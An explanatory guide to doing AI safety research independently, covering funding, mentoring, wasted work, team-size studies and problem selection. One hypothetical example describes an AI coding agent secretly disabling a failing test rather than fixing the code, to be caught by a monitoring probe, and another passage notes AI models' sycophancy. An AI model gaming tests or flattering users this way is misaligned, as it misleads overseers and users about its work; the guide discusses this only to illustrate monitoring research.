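# Doing AI safety research independently: how to keep the work from being wasted

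## What independent AI safety research is, and what an organisation normally provides

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by pursuing aims their developers never intended. Its technical side includes alignment (getting a system to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) and evaluations (testing what a model can do and how it behaves). The non-technical side deals with law, policy and the conduct of the companies that build the models.

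Most AI safety researchers work for an AI company, a university, a nonprofit or a government institute. Independent researchers have no employer, university or supervisor directing their research, and live on grants, savings or another job. They have a good deal of freedom, but nobody has a duty to check their work, so they can spend years on a result that is wrong, that someone else has already found, or that is sound but never read.

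### Forms of independence

Grant-funded independents apply to a foundation or fund for living costs over a fixed term. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth, who works on alignment and the theory of agency, reported earning about $90,000 that year, spending about a day on each grant application, and pursuing a self-chosen research agenda. Self-funded independents live on savings, sometimes because they have not yet received a first grant. Wentworth left a data science job in late 2018, tried several things, and received a first grant in late 2019.

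Spare-time researchers work on AI safety alongside a job or a degree. Marius Hobbhahn had done independent research during his doctorate for roughly a year before writing *Some advice on independent research* (2022), and was about to take six months off to do it full-time. It isn't always clear who counts as independent. One contributor to *Independent research*, a discussion page on the EA Forum, includes a bank clerk who studies AI safety in the evenings, but is unsure about a researcher at an institute who pursues a side topic with the institute's approval.

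A fellowship is a selective programme of some weeks or months that gives a researcher a mentor and usually a stipend. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), compared the projects offered by four fellowships: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. The mentoring and the stipend can both stop when the fellowship ends, even if the project is unfinished. A former fellow who continues the project while looking for a job has become an independent researcher, perhaps without choosing to.

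All of these describe who pays, which Wentworth separates from who decides what to work on. In the narrow sense, "independent" means self-employed, and in the broader sense it means having no template to follow and setting one's own agenda. A person on a personal grant who carries out a mentor's project is independent only in the narrow sense, and runs fewer of the risks covered here because the mentor has presumably thought about whether the project is worth doing. Hobbhahn also asks whether someone about to start wants to find something new or to become good at research. People who asked Hobbhahn for advice often realised while talking that they wanted the second, and for them working through a curriculum or repeating published experiments may be a better use of time.

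### How the path became common, and how large the field is

From about 2019 to 2022, funders had money for individuals while organisations had few places for them. The Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported grantmaker, spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021, according to its *May 2021* grants report (2021). The grants in that report included $35,000 for Wentworth, $60,000 for Adam Shimi to move from theoretical computer science into alignment, and about $80,000 for Tegan McCaslin's work on AI forecasting and strategy. Wentworth reported at the time that the fund complained of too few good projects to support.

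One reader of Hobbhahn's post had worked independently to avoid moving city, at a time when few organisations would hire remote staff. Wentworth also argued that the field suited independents because it was preparadigmatic: its members did not yet agree on its problems, methods or standards of success. By late 2022 Hobbhahn described independent research as one of three default options for newcomers, alongside academia and industry, and worried that it was becoming the standard answer whenever organisations had no room.

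The field has grown but is still not large. A count of staff at known AI safety organisations found about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025, when about 600 were technical and 500 worked in policy, governance and advocacy. The 2025 figure is almost certainly too low. It includes 40 technical staff at Anthropic, whereas a broader search by the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai identified 119 safety staff there and 373 across Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that three of the four companies said Glass.ai's figures were too low as well. The 2025 count also mostly leaves out academics who do safety work under another label, and it leaves out independents apart from a few one-person entries. Nobody seems to know how many independents there are.

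The number of independent researchers is probably growing. According to an estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety fellowships that year. Even if the 2025 count missed half the field, AI safety organisations could hardly hire that many newcomers at once.

### Where the work appears

Independent researchers publish mainly on three web forums, on arXiv, and at machine-learning conferences and their workshops. LessWrong is a public discussion site about reasoning and AI that hosts much of the informal debate about alignment. The Alignment Forum, its smaller sister site, is only for technical alignment research and restricts membership. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and carries more on policy, careers and funding. arXiv is a free server for preprints, which are papers that authors make public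 before peer review. A newcomer there may need an endorsement from an established arXiv author, who confirms that the newcomer may submit in a subject area but does not review the paper. Conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR publish much of the field's peer-reviewed work. They use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Their workshops are smaller meetings attached to the main conference, and they take shorter and less finished papers.

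A commenter on Wentworth's post thinks it is about equally valid to see LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as a big tent that welcomes every new idea or as a hang-out for researchers who like particular problems and styles of work. On the second view, a good idea of an unfamiliar kind may get little response, even though the forums are open.

### What an organisation supplies without being asked

A doctoral student or new employee normally gets a mentor. Hobbhahn lists the skills that independent work requires: setting an agenda, basic research technique, self-discipline, and some way of evaluating and correcting one's own results. In a doctorate or an industry team, someone makes sure the newcomer learns these skills, but a person working alone may fail to learn them and not notice. One reader of Hobbhahn's post tried to produce something entirely original without the background to tell what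 was new or which parts would be hard, got discouraged, and put off doing more for a long time. A supervisor may also urge a student to drop a failing project, while an independent researcher has to make that decision without prompting.

Adam Gleave, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, explained the grant to Shimi by saying that he set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive in isolation. Shimi had completed a doctorate and had about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Gleave counted both in his favour, and expected the mentoring to provide accountability and a second perspective. This is one grantmaker's judgement and not a comparison of outcomes, but it suggests that even a little mentoring might be enough to reduce the problems of working in isolation.

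Colleagues in an organisation object to ideas, often before anyone has written them down. An independent researcher who posts an idea online may get no response. Wentworth says that experienced researchers ignore most posts they do not find promising, partly because explaining what is wrong takes effort and partly because there is too much to read. It is therefore hard to tell from silence whether an idea has a fatal flaw or readers were just busy. According to Wentworth, people are much more likely to respond to a direct request for comments. An AI model will respond immediately, but it will be somewhat sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

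The criticism that organisations provide is not always about the quality of the research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that most feedback from outside the research team concerned optics rather than rigour. The employee was describing reviewers outside the team, though, whereas independent researchers lack the colleagues within it.

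Hobbhahn guesses, without data, that an independent project usually goes as follows. A researcher has an idea, and a funder with general knowledge of alignment finds it plausible and pays for it. After some early progress, the researcher runs into larger obstacles than expected, narrows the project, finds it still too ambitious, and settles on a small sub-question. As the grant runs out, the researcher posts an unfinished write-up, gets encouragement from a few people, and moves on dissatisfied. Hobbhahn blames a lack of structure more than a lack of talent, because independent researchers have plans, outside feedback and intermediate goals only if they create them themselves.

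For some people, the same lack of structure is the best part of the job. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes two months of moving between subfields, with a week or two on an open problem in each, and its author loved being free to choose the work every day. That trial had a fixed length and a question to answer. An attempt without either can go on for years, as in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), whose author gave up after four.

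A salaried researcher is paid even in weeks when nothing works. A grant also covers those weeks, but only until it expires, and the researcher has to find time before then to apply for the next one. Someone living on savings has a harder limit, and may have to stop when the money runs out even if the research is going well.

Of the things an organisation provides, computing power varies most from one organisation to another. The large AI companies own enormous amounts of it, but universities often do not. When the Long-Term Future Fund considered a grant to David Krueger's new safety group at Cambridge, the laboratory it was joining had around two GPUs (the processors on which researchers train and run models) per student. A student there confirmed that the shortage limited which experiments people could attempt and wasted their time. An independent researcher with no computing budget is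 limited to theory, small models, or whatever a company sells access to by the query. Outside help includes Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), which offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's model-training service for safety work on open-weight models, those whose trained parameters anyone can download. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered more of what an employer provides, with funding, computing power and office space at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, but applications closed on 31 October 2026.

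Finally, an institution lends its name. Strangers open a paper from a known laboratory because of where it comes from, and the laboratory's staff pass it around. The name also lets a grantmaker or employer who has never met the researcher judge their skill or work. A degree does this automatically, but independent research comes with no certificate, so the researcher, as Hobbhahn puts it, has to make one. Public work can serve as one. Rodriguez says in *It’s still up to us in 2027* (November 2026) that AI safety organisations want people who can direct themselves and already know the field, and that they look for writing and side projects as evidence.

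### Three kinds of wasted work

*Independent research* quotes Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021, who named three pitfalls of independent research when writing about McCaslin's grant. The research can drift from the field's actual concerns, which Eth considered the largest danger. It can suffer from a lack of feedback. It can also get less attention than equally good work from an organisation, because it has no network through which people would naturally share it. Eth was drawing on experience of judging grants and had no figures on how often each pitfall occurs. Together with duplication, these pitfalls lead to three kinds of waste, grouped by what happens to the research.

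Some work is wrong because a proof has a gap, the code has a bug, or the experiment could never have supported the conclusion. The remedy is to have a competent person look for the error, ideally once when the plan is ready and again when there is a result. Reading more will not reliably reveal the error, and publicising the work will spread it.

Independent researchers can waste effort on work that somebody has already done. Wentworth quotes Shimi's observation that most people who try to go in a new direction end up choosing the most obvious one, which everybody has already tried. Wentworth thinks the risk is greatest when an idea relies on tools that most people in the field already have, such as programming and a little machine learning. Checking the work carefully does not reveal duplication, because a duplicate can be entirely correct. It helps to search the literature before starting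 and then ask people who know the area, since a search cannot find unpublished work. Negative results, which show that an approach did not work or that an expected effect was absent, are especially likely to be remembered by somebody but never written down. Accidentally repeating work is wasteful in a way that deliberately repeating an experiment to check its result is not, and Hobbhahn rejects the idea that new research is always better than replication.

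Some work is sound but goes unused. It may answer a question that no one needed answered. Researchers can guard against this by writing down a theory of change before they begin, setting out the steps by which the research would make AI safer and who would have to act on it. Or the right readers may never come across the work. Eth thought that McCaslin's research, which had stayed close to the field's concerns, deserved more attention than it had received, and that many people who would have found it valuable did not know it existed. Eth advised promoting the work more actively and posting more of it unfinished, which would also let other people comment.

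## Whether to work independently

Independent researchers have to arrange their own mentoring and criticism, which an organisation would otherwise provide, or do without them, so they should have a reason for working alone.

### Hobbhahn's paradox

In *Some advice on independent research*, Hobbhahn describes an apparent paradox that seems to imply hardly anyone should do independent research. Doing it well takes a good research agenda and the skill and discipline to carry it out. Organisations usually want to hire people who have these, so such people don't need to work alone. People who lack them have more trouble getting hired, but their independent research will probably also be poor or inefficient unless they have a mentor or unusual talent.

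Hobbhahn doesn't accept this conclusion. The argument assumes that anyone good enough can get a job, but organisations can only take as many people as they have money and managers for. Hobbhahn later helped found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. While hiring for it in 2023, Hobbhahn guessed, without a solid method, that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places. The low figure counted people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high figure included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. Fellowships now train more people than organisations could easily hire, so the shortage of places has probably not gone away. A rejection is therefore only weak evidence that someone can't do the work, though it isn't evidence that they can.

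Hobbhahn thinks independent research most obviously makes sense as a side project or a transition between jobs, lasting less than a year or so. A master's or doctoral student whose main research is unrelated to AI safety already has some of the necessary skills and can make progress without being an expert in the field.

Working independently can also make sense for someone whose agenda no organisation is pursuing, if a funder thinks it worthwhile. An employer might want to hire the person but not support the project. Hobbhahn's main example is Wentworth, and in 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, seemed to be on a similar path. Hobbhahn thinks an agenda good enough to get funding probably deserves more than one person's time, so its inventor should eventually start mentoring others. Wentworth had already supervised many participants in the MATS fellowship, and Hobbhahn considered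 the results great.

Other reasons for working independently have less to do with the research itself. Some people can't or don't want to work full-time because of family or other commitments. Some want to live in a particular place, or value complete freedom over what they study. Others would take a job if there were one, and independent work can prepare them for a later opening. Hobbhahn hoped in 2022 that this last situation would be temporary. Someone waiting for a job should probably choose projects that a future employer will recognise as relevant, whereas someone with an unusual agenda has no reason to.

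### Producing results or building skills

Hobbhahn thinks the most important question for anyone about to start is whether they want to find something new or become good at research. The answer affects what counts as success. A project meant to produce results succeeds if it adds to what people know or makes existing knowledge more precise. A project meant to build skills can succeed even if nobody uses the result, because the researcher can now do something that was previously too hard.

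People who do not separate learning from doing original research may judge themselves by the wrong standard. A beginner may learn more from spending three months reproducing a published experiment than from attempting something original, even though the reproduction discovers nothing new. An experienced researcher who spends three months on textbooks may be putting off research.

Hobbhahn suggests that someone who plans to work alone for half a year and then apply for jobs should aim to produce evidence that they understand the frontier of their research area and can contribute to it. Someone who wants to stay independent for several years needs evidence to convince funders that they have a solid plan and can execute it. The same work might serve both purposes, but a replication with clean code is probably better evidence for an employer than for a funder deciding whether to back a new agenda.

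Working alone may not be a good way to build skills, and there are alternatives. Hobbhahn thinks that joining a programme such as MATS or AI Safety Camp is almost surely better than working alone if the interests overlap, and that people should apply even if they expect to be rejected. Applying takes little effort compared with the value of a place, and some of the application questions are useful exercises in themselves.

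### The case for working independently

Hobbhahn's situations are mostly about what suits the researcher. Wentworth argues more ambitiously, in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, that the field needs people who work independently. According to Wentworth, researchers lack answers about alignment and agency, and their ways of framing the questions are almost certainly not good enough either, so somebody has to come up with new ones. Organisations and senior researchers have already committed to strategies based on existing framings, whereas an independent researcher can start from a personal view of what the key problems are.

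Wentworth admits that this freedom has a drawback, and quotes the historian of science Thomas Kuhn on the study of light before Newton. Writers on optics had no common beliefs to build on, so each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and in their books they often argued with rival schools as much as they described nature. An alignment researcher with a new framing must similarly explain why they chose the problem, why their tools seem promising and what success would look like, partly so that others can engage with the work and partly to get paid.

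This argument applies to some parts of AI safety more than others. In 2021 Wentworth could describe alignment as largely a problem that had not happened yet, in a technology nobody had invented yet. Researchers can now study many kinds of misbehaviour in AI models that people use every day, and someone who wants to test models for deception can learn a lot from colleagues who have run such tests. The argument is more convincing for the theory of agency, where it is less clear that an experienced colleague would have the right concepts.

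A field without agreed standards also makes it harder for independent researchers to tell how they are doing. *My first year in AI alignment*, by a former software engineer who worked on theory in 2022, lists a few possible signs of progress, such as posts written, theorems proved and compliments received. The engineer had few of these and took that as weak evidence of doing a bad job, but people kept saying that good results are hard to get and that one should just keep going. It is hard to see what would have settled the question. A preparadigmatic field leaves room for original thinkers, but it also lets people who are making no progress continue for a long time without knowing it.

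A second argument for independence is that organisations make people do the wrong research. Many people in alignment believe most researchers do worse work independently than in an organisation. One forum commenter replied that much of the best work seems to come from independents and very small organisations, even though many independents fail to get anywhere. The commenter agreed that organisations get more reliable output from the people they hire, but thought a large fraction of it did more harm than good. People who stop making progress on a hard problem drift into machine-learning engineering, and several alignment researchers who joined AI companies ended up doing capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful.

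*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay against working at the leading AI companies, gives a possible reason to work independently. It argues that these companies want to build ever larger models, so research that does not serve this aim has trouble surviving, and that employees have a financial incentive to play down the long-term consequences. *What just happened?* makes the related complaint that the boundary between alignment and capabilities research gradually eroded because people in the alignment community were too afraid to criticise powerful figures in public.

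Nobody in this dispute has counted good and bad papers by type of employer, so the claim about where the best work comes from is an impression. It also depends on who counts as independent. The commenter's examples of very small organisations included Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which had teams of three or four people. Those people had colleagues who could object to their ideas and were not independent in the sense used here. If small organisations did most of the good work, that would be a reason to join or start one.

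The argument about incentives is mainly about the large AI companies, although the commenter also thought that people at universities tend to chase prestige or drift into capabilities work. Someone who finds it convincing could still work for a nonprofit or a government institute. It seems to be a better argument for choosing an organisation carefully than for joining none.

### The case for an employer or supervisor

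The most obvious objection to independent research is the financial risk. Hobbhahn came to think that almost nobody with a family or an established career would take it, and that independent research was a temporary solution for a small subset of people. Someone who would spend every third month worrying about rent is unlikely to do their best thinking, even with more freedom.

Organisations also hold research to a higher standard, because colleagues ask for missing experiments and point out when a result is probably a bug. One independent researcher, who had given up income to work on alignment, expected to be much more effective in a group, with someone to share the routine coding and a reviewer to point out mistakes.

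For beginners, the main question is how fast they will learn. One researcher at an alignment nonprofit doubted that independents would often become great senior researchers if they never worked with very experienced people, and thought that no other field leaves its junior members without supervision. Someone replied that Einstein had his best year working that way. He is a fair counterexample to the claim that supervision is necessary, but his case is weak evidence about how a typical newcomer would do. The researcher also worried that two years of independent research with little output wouldn't look good on a CV, whereas a doctorate with no great insights still ends with a title.

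Working independently can also make it harder to get results adopted. The leading AI companies may ignore even a brilliant alignment idea, partly for social reasons, though independent researchers sometimes expect them to take it up. Someone who works at the company can at least explain the idea to colleagues over lunch and answer their objections.

People may mistake the appeal of seeing themselves as independent researchers for a reason to become one. Wentworth addresses readers who are excited to forge their own path in a field where everyone is confused, and assumes that they won't be aiming for minor contributions. Many people would like to think of themselves that way. *My first year in AI alignment* describes finding the idea of receiving a research problem from somebody else bizarre, and feeling especially well suited to independent research, "modulo the question of how good I am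 at it". That qualification is important because enjoying freedom makes it easier to keep working but doesn't make the work correct. Somebody who would turn down a good job mainly because employees seem less original should be suspicious of their own reasoning.

### Studies of inventors and scientists

Nobody has compared independent AI safety researchers with similar people who had jobs, but there are large studies of whether people working alone produce better or worse inventions and papers in general.

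In *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, Singh and Fleming (2010) found that lone inventors were less likely to produce breakthroughs and more likely to produce particularly poor inventions, especially if they had no affiliation with an organisation. The study used more than half a million patents to test the common belief that people who work alone have more varied results, failing more often but also producing more breakthroughs. Singh and Fleming had expected collaborators to have fewer very poor results because they weed out bad ideas more rigorously, and more extreme successes because they have more knowledge to combine.

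This is evidence against the idea that working independently, though risky, raises the chance of a huge success. A later comparison of patents from 1985 to 2009 found the same disadvantage for utility patents, which protect how something works, but not for design patents, which protect how it looks. The proposed explanation is that a design is hard to divide among a team. By analogy, working alone might do less harm to someone developing a single theoretical idea than to someone running a large experiment, which a group could divide into writing code, collecting data and checking the analysis. No one has tested this in AI safety.

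Small teams came off better in a famous study from 2019. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to distinguish works that open up a new direction from works that develop an existing one, and used a disruption index based on citations:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

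F is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one reference but not the paper. D is 1 if later papers cite the paper and none cite its references, and −1 if every later paper that cites either the paper or its references cites both. For example, a paper with F = 6, B = 2 and R = 2 has a D of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4.

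Their preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), covers an earlier set of more than 50 million works. As teams grew from one person to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were about as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but solo papers were 72% more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive. Some of the effect of team size arose because different people do different kinds of science, but nearly two thirds of it remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same authors' work in teams of different sizes and controlled for the papers' content.

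Other researchers have since argued that the effect comes largely from how the index is calculated. Larger teams cite more references. Each additional reference makes it more likely that a later paper citing the team's paper will also cite something on its reference list, which moves the later paper from F to B. It also increases R by adding papers that cite only the reference. Suppose the paper in the example had a longer reference list, so that one of the six papers in F moved to B and R rose from 2 to 12. The score would fall from 0.4 to (5 − 3) / 20 = 0.1, although the paper's content and influence were the same.

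*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) found that the negative effect of team size on the disruption index was remarkably small and became positive for teams of eight or more. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) defended the original finding, reporting that it holds after accounting for the length of reference lists. It also reported that studies which follow citations for only five years can wrongly show the opposite, because small teams' contributions may take a decade or more to be recognised.

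Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, then tested this on about 47 million papers. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, and recalculated the index. Disruption now rose with team size, whether they followed citations for 2 years, 30 years or without a limit, so the five-year window can't explain their result. They also built a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time. It was better than the old one at identifying work that experts had recognised as a breakthrough, such as Nobel Prize-winning papers, and it also rose with team size in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

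*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) explains why it is still unclear whether to control for the length of reference lists. If lists differ only because citing habits changed over time, ignoring their length biases the comparison. But if working in a large team causes people to build on more existing work, longer lists may be part of the reason large teams disrupt less, and controlling for length would remove a real effect. Huang and Xie's check against recognised breakthroughs makes their side more convincing, although prize committees may have their own preferences about teams. In any case, the claim that small teams disrupt more is no longer a good reason to work alone.

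Even if the original finding were right, it would be hard to apply to independent AI safety researchers. A sole author may be a professor with a salary, a department and colleagues, so you can't tell from the number of names on a paper whether the research was independent. Wu and colleagues also found exceptions in engineering and computing. Their data covered only journals, but researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, where much AI safety research also appears. The patent studies are closer in one way, because Singh and Fleming looked separately at inventors without an organisation, but a patentable device is quite different from an argument about how AI systems might behave.

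All these studies also include only finished papers, patents or software, so they leave out people who worked for two years and finished nothing. They therefore provide some evidence about the quality of the work lone researchers complete, but not about how likely someone who starts out alone is to complete anything.

Two of the secondary findings may still be useful to independents. Papers by small teams took longer to attract attention, and the average delay score for one- and two-person teams was about four times that of ten-person teams. A researcher on a one-year grant may therefore have to apply for the next one long before anybody has cited the work. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged major government funders, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be conservative, applicants may anticipate this,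 or a funded proposal may tie people to a plan. Independents who live on grants might face the same pressures, though Wentworth's one-day applications seem to leave more freedom than a government proposal would.

The interests of the field and the individual can also differ. In *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans told UChicago News that funders should act like venture capitalists and pay for many small, largely unconnected efforts, most of which will fail. This can make sense for a funder who supports fifty people and needs only a few to succeed, but each of those people has only one career, so working this way may be a bad choice for most of them.

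### Three careers and survivorship bias

Published career histories show more directly what happens to people who try. Wentworth got a first grant in late 2019, about a year after leaving a data science job, but had already been writing on LessWrong and researching questions about agency while employed. Wentworth guesses that someone with a similar background who knew from the start what they wanted might need only a few months to get a grant. Wentworth had no graduate degree, but had done undergraduate coursework much like that of a doctoral programme.

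Newcomers to alignment research evidently don't need to be confident of their own importance. Wentworth advises them to ask what the most important problems in the field are and how they are going to solve them. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, commented in 2021 that this should not scare off people who would never dream of announcing that they were aiming for a major contribution, since he was like that too. Wentworth accepted Byrnes's story as a good example of another way into the field.

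*My first year in AI alignment* describes a year with a less certain ending. At the start of 2022, its author had just finished a programming retreat and expected to go back to software engineering. The author had studied mathematics and physics, dropped out of college twice, and struggled with a lifelong attention problem. An introductory course on AI safety ended with a four-week project, which the author used to work out what optimisation is. The project went well, so the author continued it, and by December it looked like it could easily take several more months.

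The author had no mentor or research partner and did not regularly discuss the research with anyone, but felt there was a community that could provide money and an exchange of ideas. Paying graduate students the minimum wage to sit nearby and do their own work helped most, because it made concentrating easier. People rarely objected when the author explained the optimisation ideas, but nobody said they could use them. In December the author tried to apply the ideas to other alignment problems and counted the inconclusive results as evidence against their usefulness.

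The comments under the post, however, show some demand for the research. One reader had been eagerly waiting for more of it and, dissatisfied with what was available, had started a separate attempt to make sense of optimisation, using some of the same sources. This reader asked to compare notes. Another said that being able to answer any question about optimisation would be hugely valuable. Somebody was therefore already at risk of duplicating the work, but the author learned about this and the demand only after writing about the year as a whole.

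Estimating one's own chances from these three people would be a mistake because of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from those who came through a process while overlooking those who did not. Suppose that 100 people try independent research, 10 get repeated grants, and 8 of those 10 write about how they did it. If only 2 of the other 90 write anything, a reader will find ten accounts, eight of them by people who succeeded, and may conclude that most people succeed, when nine out of ten did not. Advice has the same problem. If the eight successful people who wrote about it all left their jobs before they had a grant, leaving early may look like a good idea even if most of the other 90 did the same.

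Accounts of giving up, such as *I'm leaving AI alignment*, offset the bias towards success stories a little, but there are too few of them to estimate a failure rate. A survey of people who are independent today would make the path look worse than it was, because it would miss some of the most successful, who have stopped being independent. Hobbhahn helped found an organisation, and Nanda went on to lead an interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

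### A short test

The following questions come from the arguments above, and no one has checked whether they predict success. It's worth writing down the answers and showing them to someone who has no reason to soften their criticism.

1. **Have you applied elsewhere?** If not, apply for some jobs, doctorates or fellowships before going independent. You can't know which side of Hobbhahn's paradox you are on without trying, and you can still turn an offer down.

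2. **Are you after results or skills?** If you mainly want skills, look for a course, programme or job that teaches them faster. If you mainly want results, you should be able to point to some research you have already finished, even if it was small or in another field.

3. **Why is no organisation doing this project?** A good answer might be that it relies on knowledge few people in AI safety have, or that every group has other priorities. If you don't know, ask someone in the group whose work is closest. They may already be doing it.

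4. **Who will tell you when you are wrong?** Name a person who understands the subject and has agreed to read your work at regular intervals. An AI model or a general hope of forum comments doesn't count.

5. **How long can you afford to continue if nobody pays you?** Count only money you already have, and allow for the months you will need to find a job afterwards.

If you can't answer the fourth question, it is probably too early to work full-time on your own, even with a grant. If you lack only the money, you could start in the evenings, as Wentworth did before leaving a job, and see whether anyone finds the first results useful.

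## Choosing a problem, planning the project and getting the plan criticised

### Where the usual project goes wrong

Hobbhahn's *Some advice on independent research* describes how an independent project goes by default. The researcher wins a grant with a plausible proposal, makes early progress, runs into obstacles, narrows the question twice, and writes up and publishes the unfinished project as the grant runs out. No single decision along the way looks like a mistake. Hobbhahn was guessing from experience, but the account is detailed enough to show where another person could have helped.

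Criticism is easiest to act on before the grant is awarded. A funder with general knowledge of alignment can see that an idea is plausible, but may not know that the necessary data doesn't exist or that two groups have already tried the idea. Someone who has worked on the same problem could point this out in half an hour. During the first weeks of the project, when things are going well, a critic might ask whether the researcher has tried the hardest part yet or only the easy parts.

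When a project runs into obstacles, someone who has run similar experiments can often tell whether they are ordinary difficulties or a sign that the approach is wrong. When the researcher narrows the question, somebody should ask who would still want the answer. The reasons for doing the original project may not apply to the smaller question, but this is easy to overlook because the smaller question feels manageable. Finally, a reader who sees an outline a month or two before the money runs out can ask for a missing experiment while there is still time to run it. By default, the researcher gets feedback only after publication, when it is friendly but too late to improve the work.

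Hobbhahn thinks people follow this path partly because they don't know about the alternatives or don't think they could take them. Asking a stranger for criticism can feel scary, especially to someone who doesn't yet feel part of the field, but independent researchers have to arrange it themselves.

### Choosing a problem

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, asked the chemists he ate lunch with what the important problems in their field were, and later which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important. Wentworth tells newcomers to ask themselves Hamming's questions, because their most common mistake is to have no idea what is holding alignment back or how their work would help. Wentworth guesses that a large majority of people who can answer clearly get funding.

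An ambitious answer can still lead to a bad project. Someone might decide that the most important problem is making superhuman AI honest, propose to solve it alone in six months, and end up on Hobbhahn's default path. In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, Hamming said that time travel and antigravity were not important problems, because nobody had a reasonable way to attack them. Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, teaches its students Hamming's talk along with a checklist from clinical medicine for research questions, which should be feasible, interesting, novel, ethical and relevant. Feasibility probably matters most for people working alone, who have little computing power and nobody to share the work with.

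A theory of change explains how something feasible would help with an important problem. *So you want to work on technical AI safety* recommends having one at every level, so that today's experiment helps the project and the project helps a longer research agenda. A researcher who can't explain why the day's work matters for the agenda may be making no progress.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can detect that an AI coding agent has secretly disabled a failing test instead of fixing the code. The theory of change might be that the probe catches cases that someone reading the code would miss, that it still works on larger models, and that companies running coding agents add it to their monitoring. Any of these steps could fail. One person can test the first, but the last depends on people at the companies, so it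 would be sensible to ask one of them whether they would use such a probe.

People can also write a convincing theory of change for a project they chose for other reasons. Wentworth warns that once someone has chosen a strategy, justifying it doesn't make it any more correct. It may help to write down a few other projects you considered and why you rejected them. If you didn't consider any others, you probably wrote the theory of change to justify a choice you had already made.

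Adam Shimi has remarked that people looking for an untried direction usually pick the most obvious one, which makes sense if they have all read the same posts and learned the same programming tools. Wentworth's remedy is to use knowledge, or a combination of knowledge, that others in the field lack. Wentworth has drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, and suggests evolutionary biology and user interface design as other rich sources. A former accountant might know a lot about how people hide things from auditors. Such knowledge may not yield a useful analogy, though, so the accountant would still need someone who knows AI models to check that it holds.

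Wentworth considers it a very promising sign if an existing alignment strategy seems obviously wrong to you for reasons most LessWrong readers wouldn't notice. But you may have misunderstood the work. You can check by leaving a comment that summarises the argument and explains your objection, since authors often reply.

Newcomers who rely on published papers can also be late to a topic. *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into parts that may be easier to interpret. They were popular for a while and many papers made small improvements to them, but by September 2025 Nanda thought such papers were no longer worth much. A newcomer who saw how many recent papers there were might have concluded the opposite. Nanda had contributed to this line of research and admitted that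 calling it a fad was controversial. Newcomers could reasonably ask a few active researchers which popular topics they have stopped working on, and why.

### Checking for earlier work

Experienced researchers also repeat old work, sometimes as a whole community. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how this happened in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. Chris Olah introduced the term in 2020 for work on image models, and his group turned to language models in 2021. Researchers in natural language processing had already been analysing the insides of such models since at least 2016.

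The two communities barely read each other's work. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many of the language researchers didn't know it existed. Popular guides for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability began their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022. When the newer community began to publish at academic conferences, members of the older one complained that it was reinventing their methods and rediscovering their findings. Saphra and Wiegreffe had worked in the older field, but they also credit the newer community with discoveries that excited the older one.

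Researchers who used probes on language models in the 2010s found that, without careful experimental design, many methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. A high score therefore didn't show that the model had learned anything. In the invented project on coding agents, a newcomer who reads nothing written before 2021 may not learn this, and could spend six months on a probe without trying it on an untrained model.

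Researchers sometimes miss earlier work because it uses different words. Casper (2023), in *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, argues that AI safety researchers studied "superposition" and "polysemanticity" without engaging much with a literature on "entanglement" that went back to at least 2012. All three terms concern networks that mix several concepts in the same neurons. Searching for "superposition" would have missed most of the older papers. A safer approach is to search for a plain-language description of the research problem, then check the references of the results for other names for the problem. An AI model can help with this.

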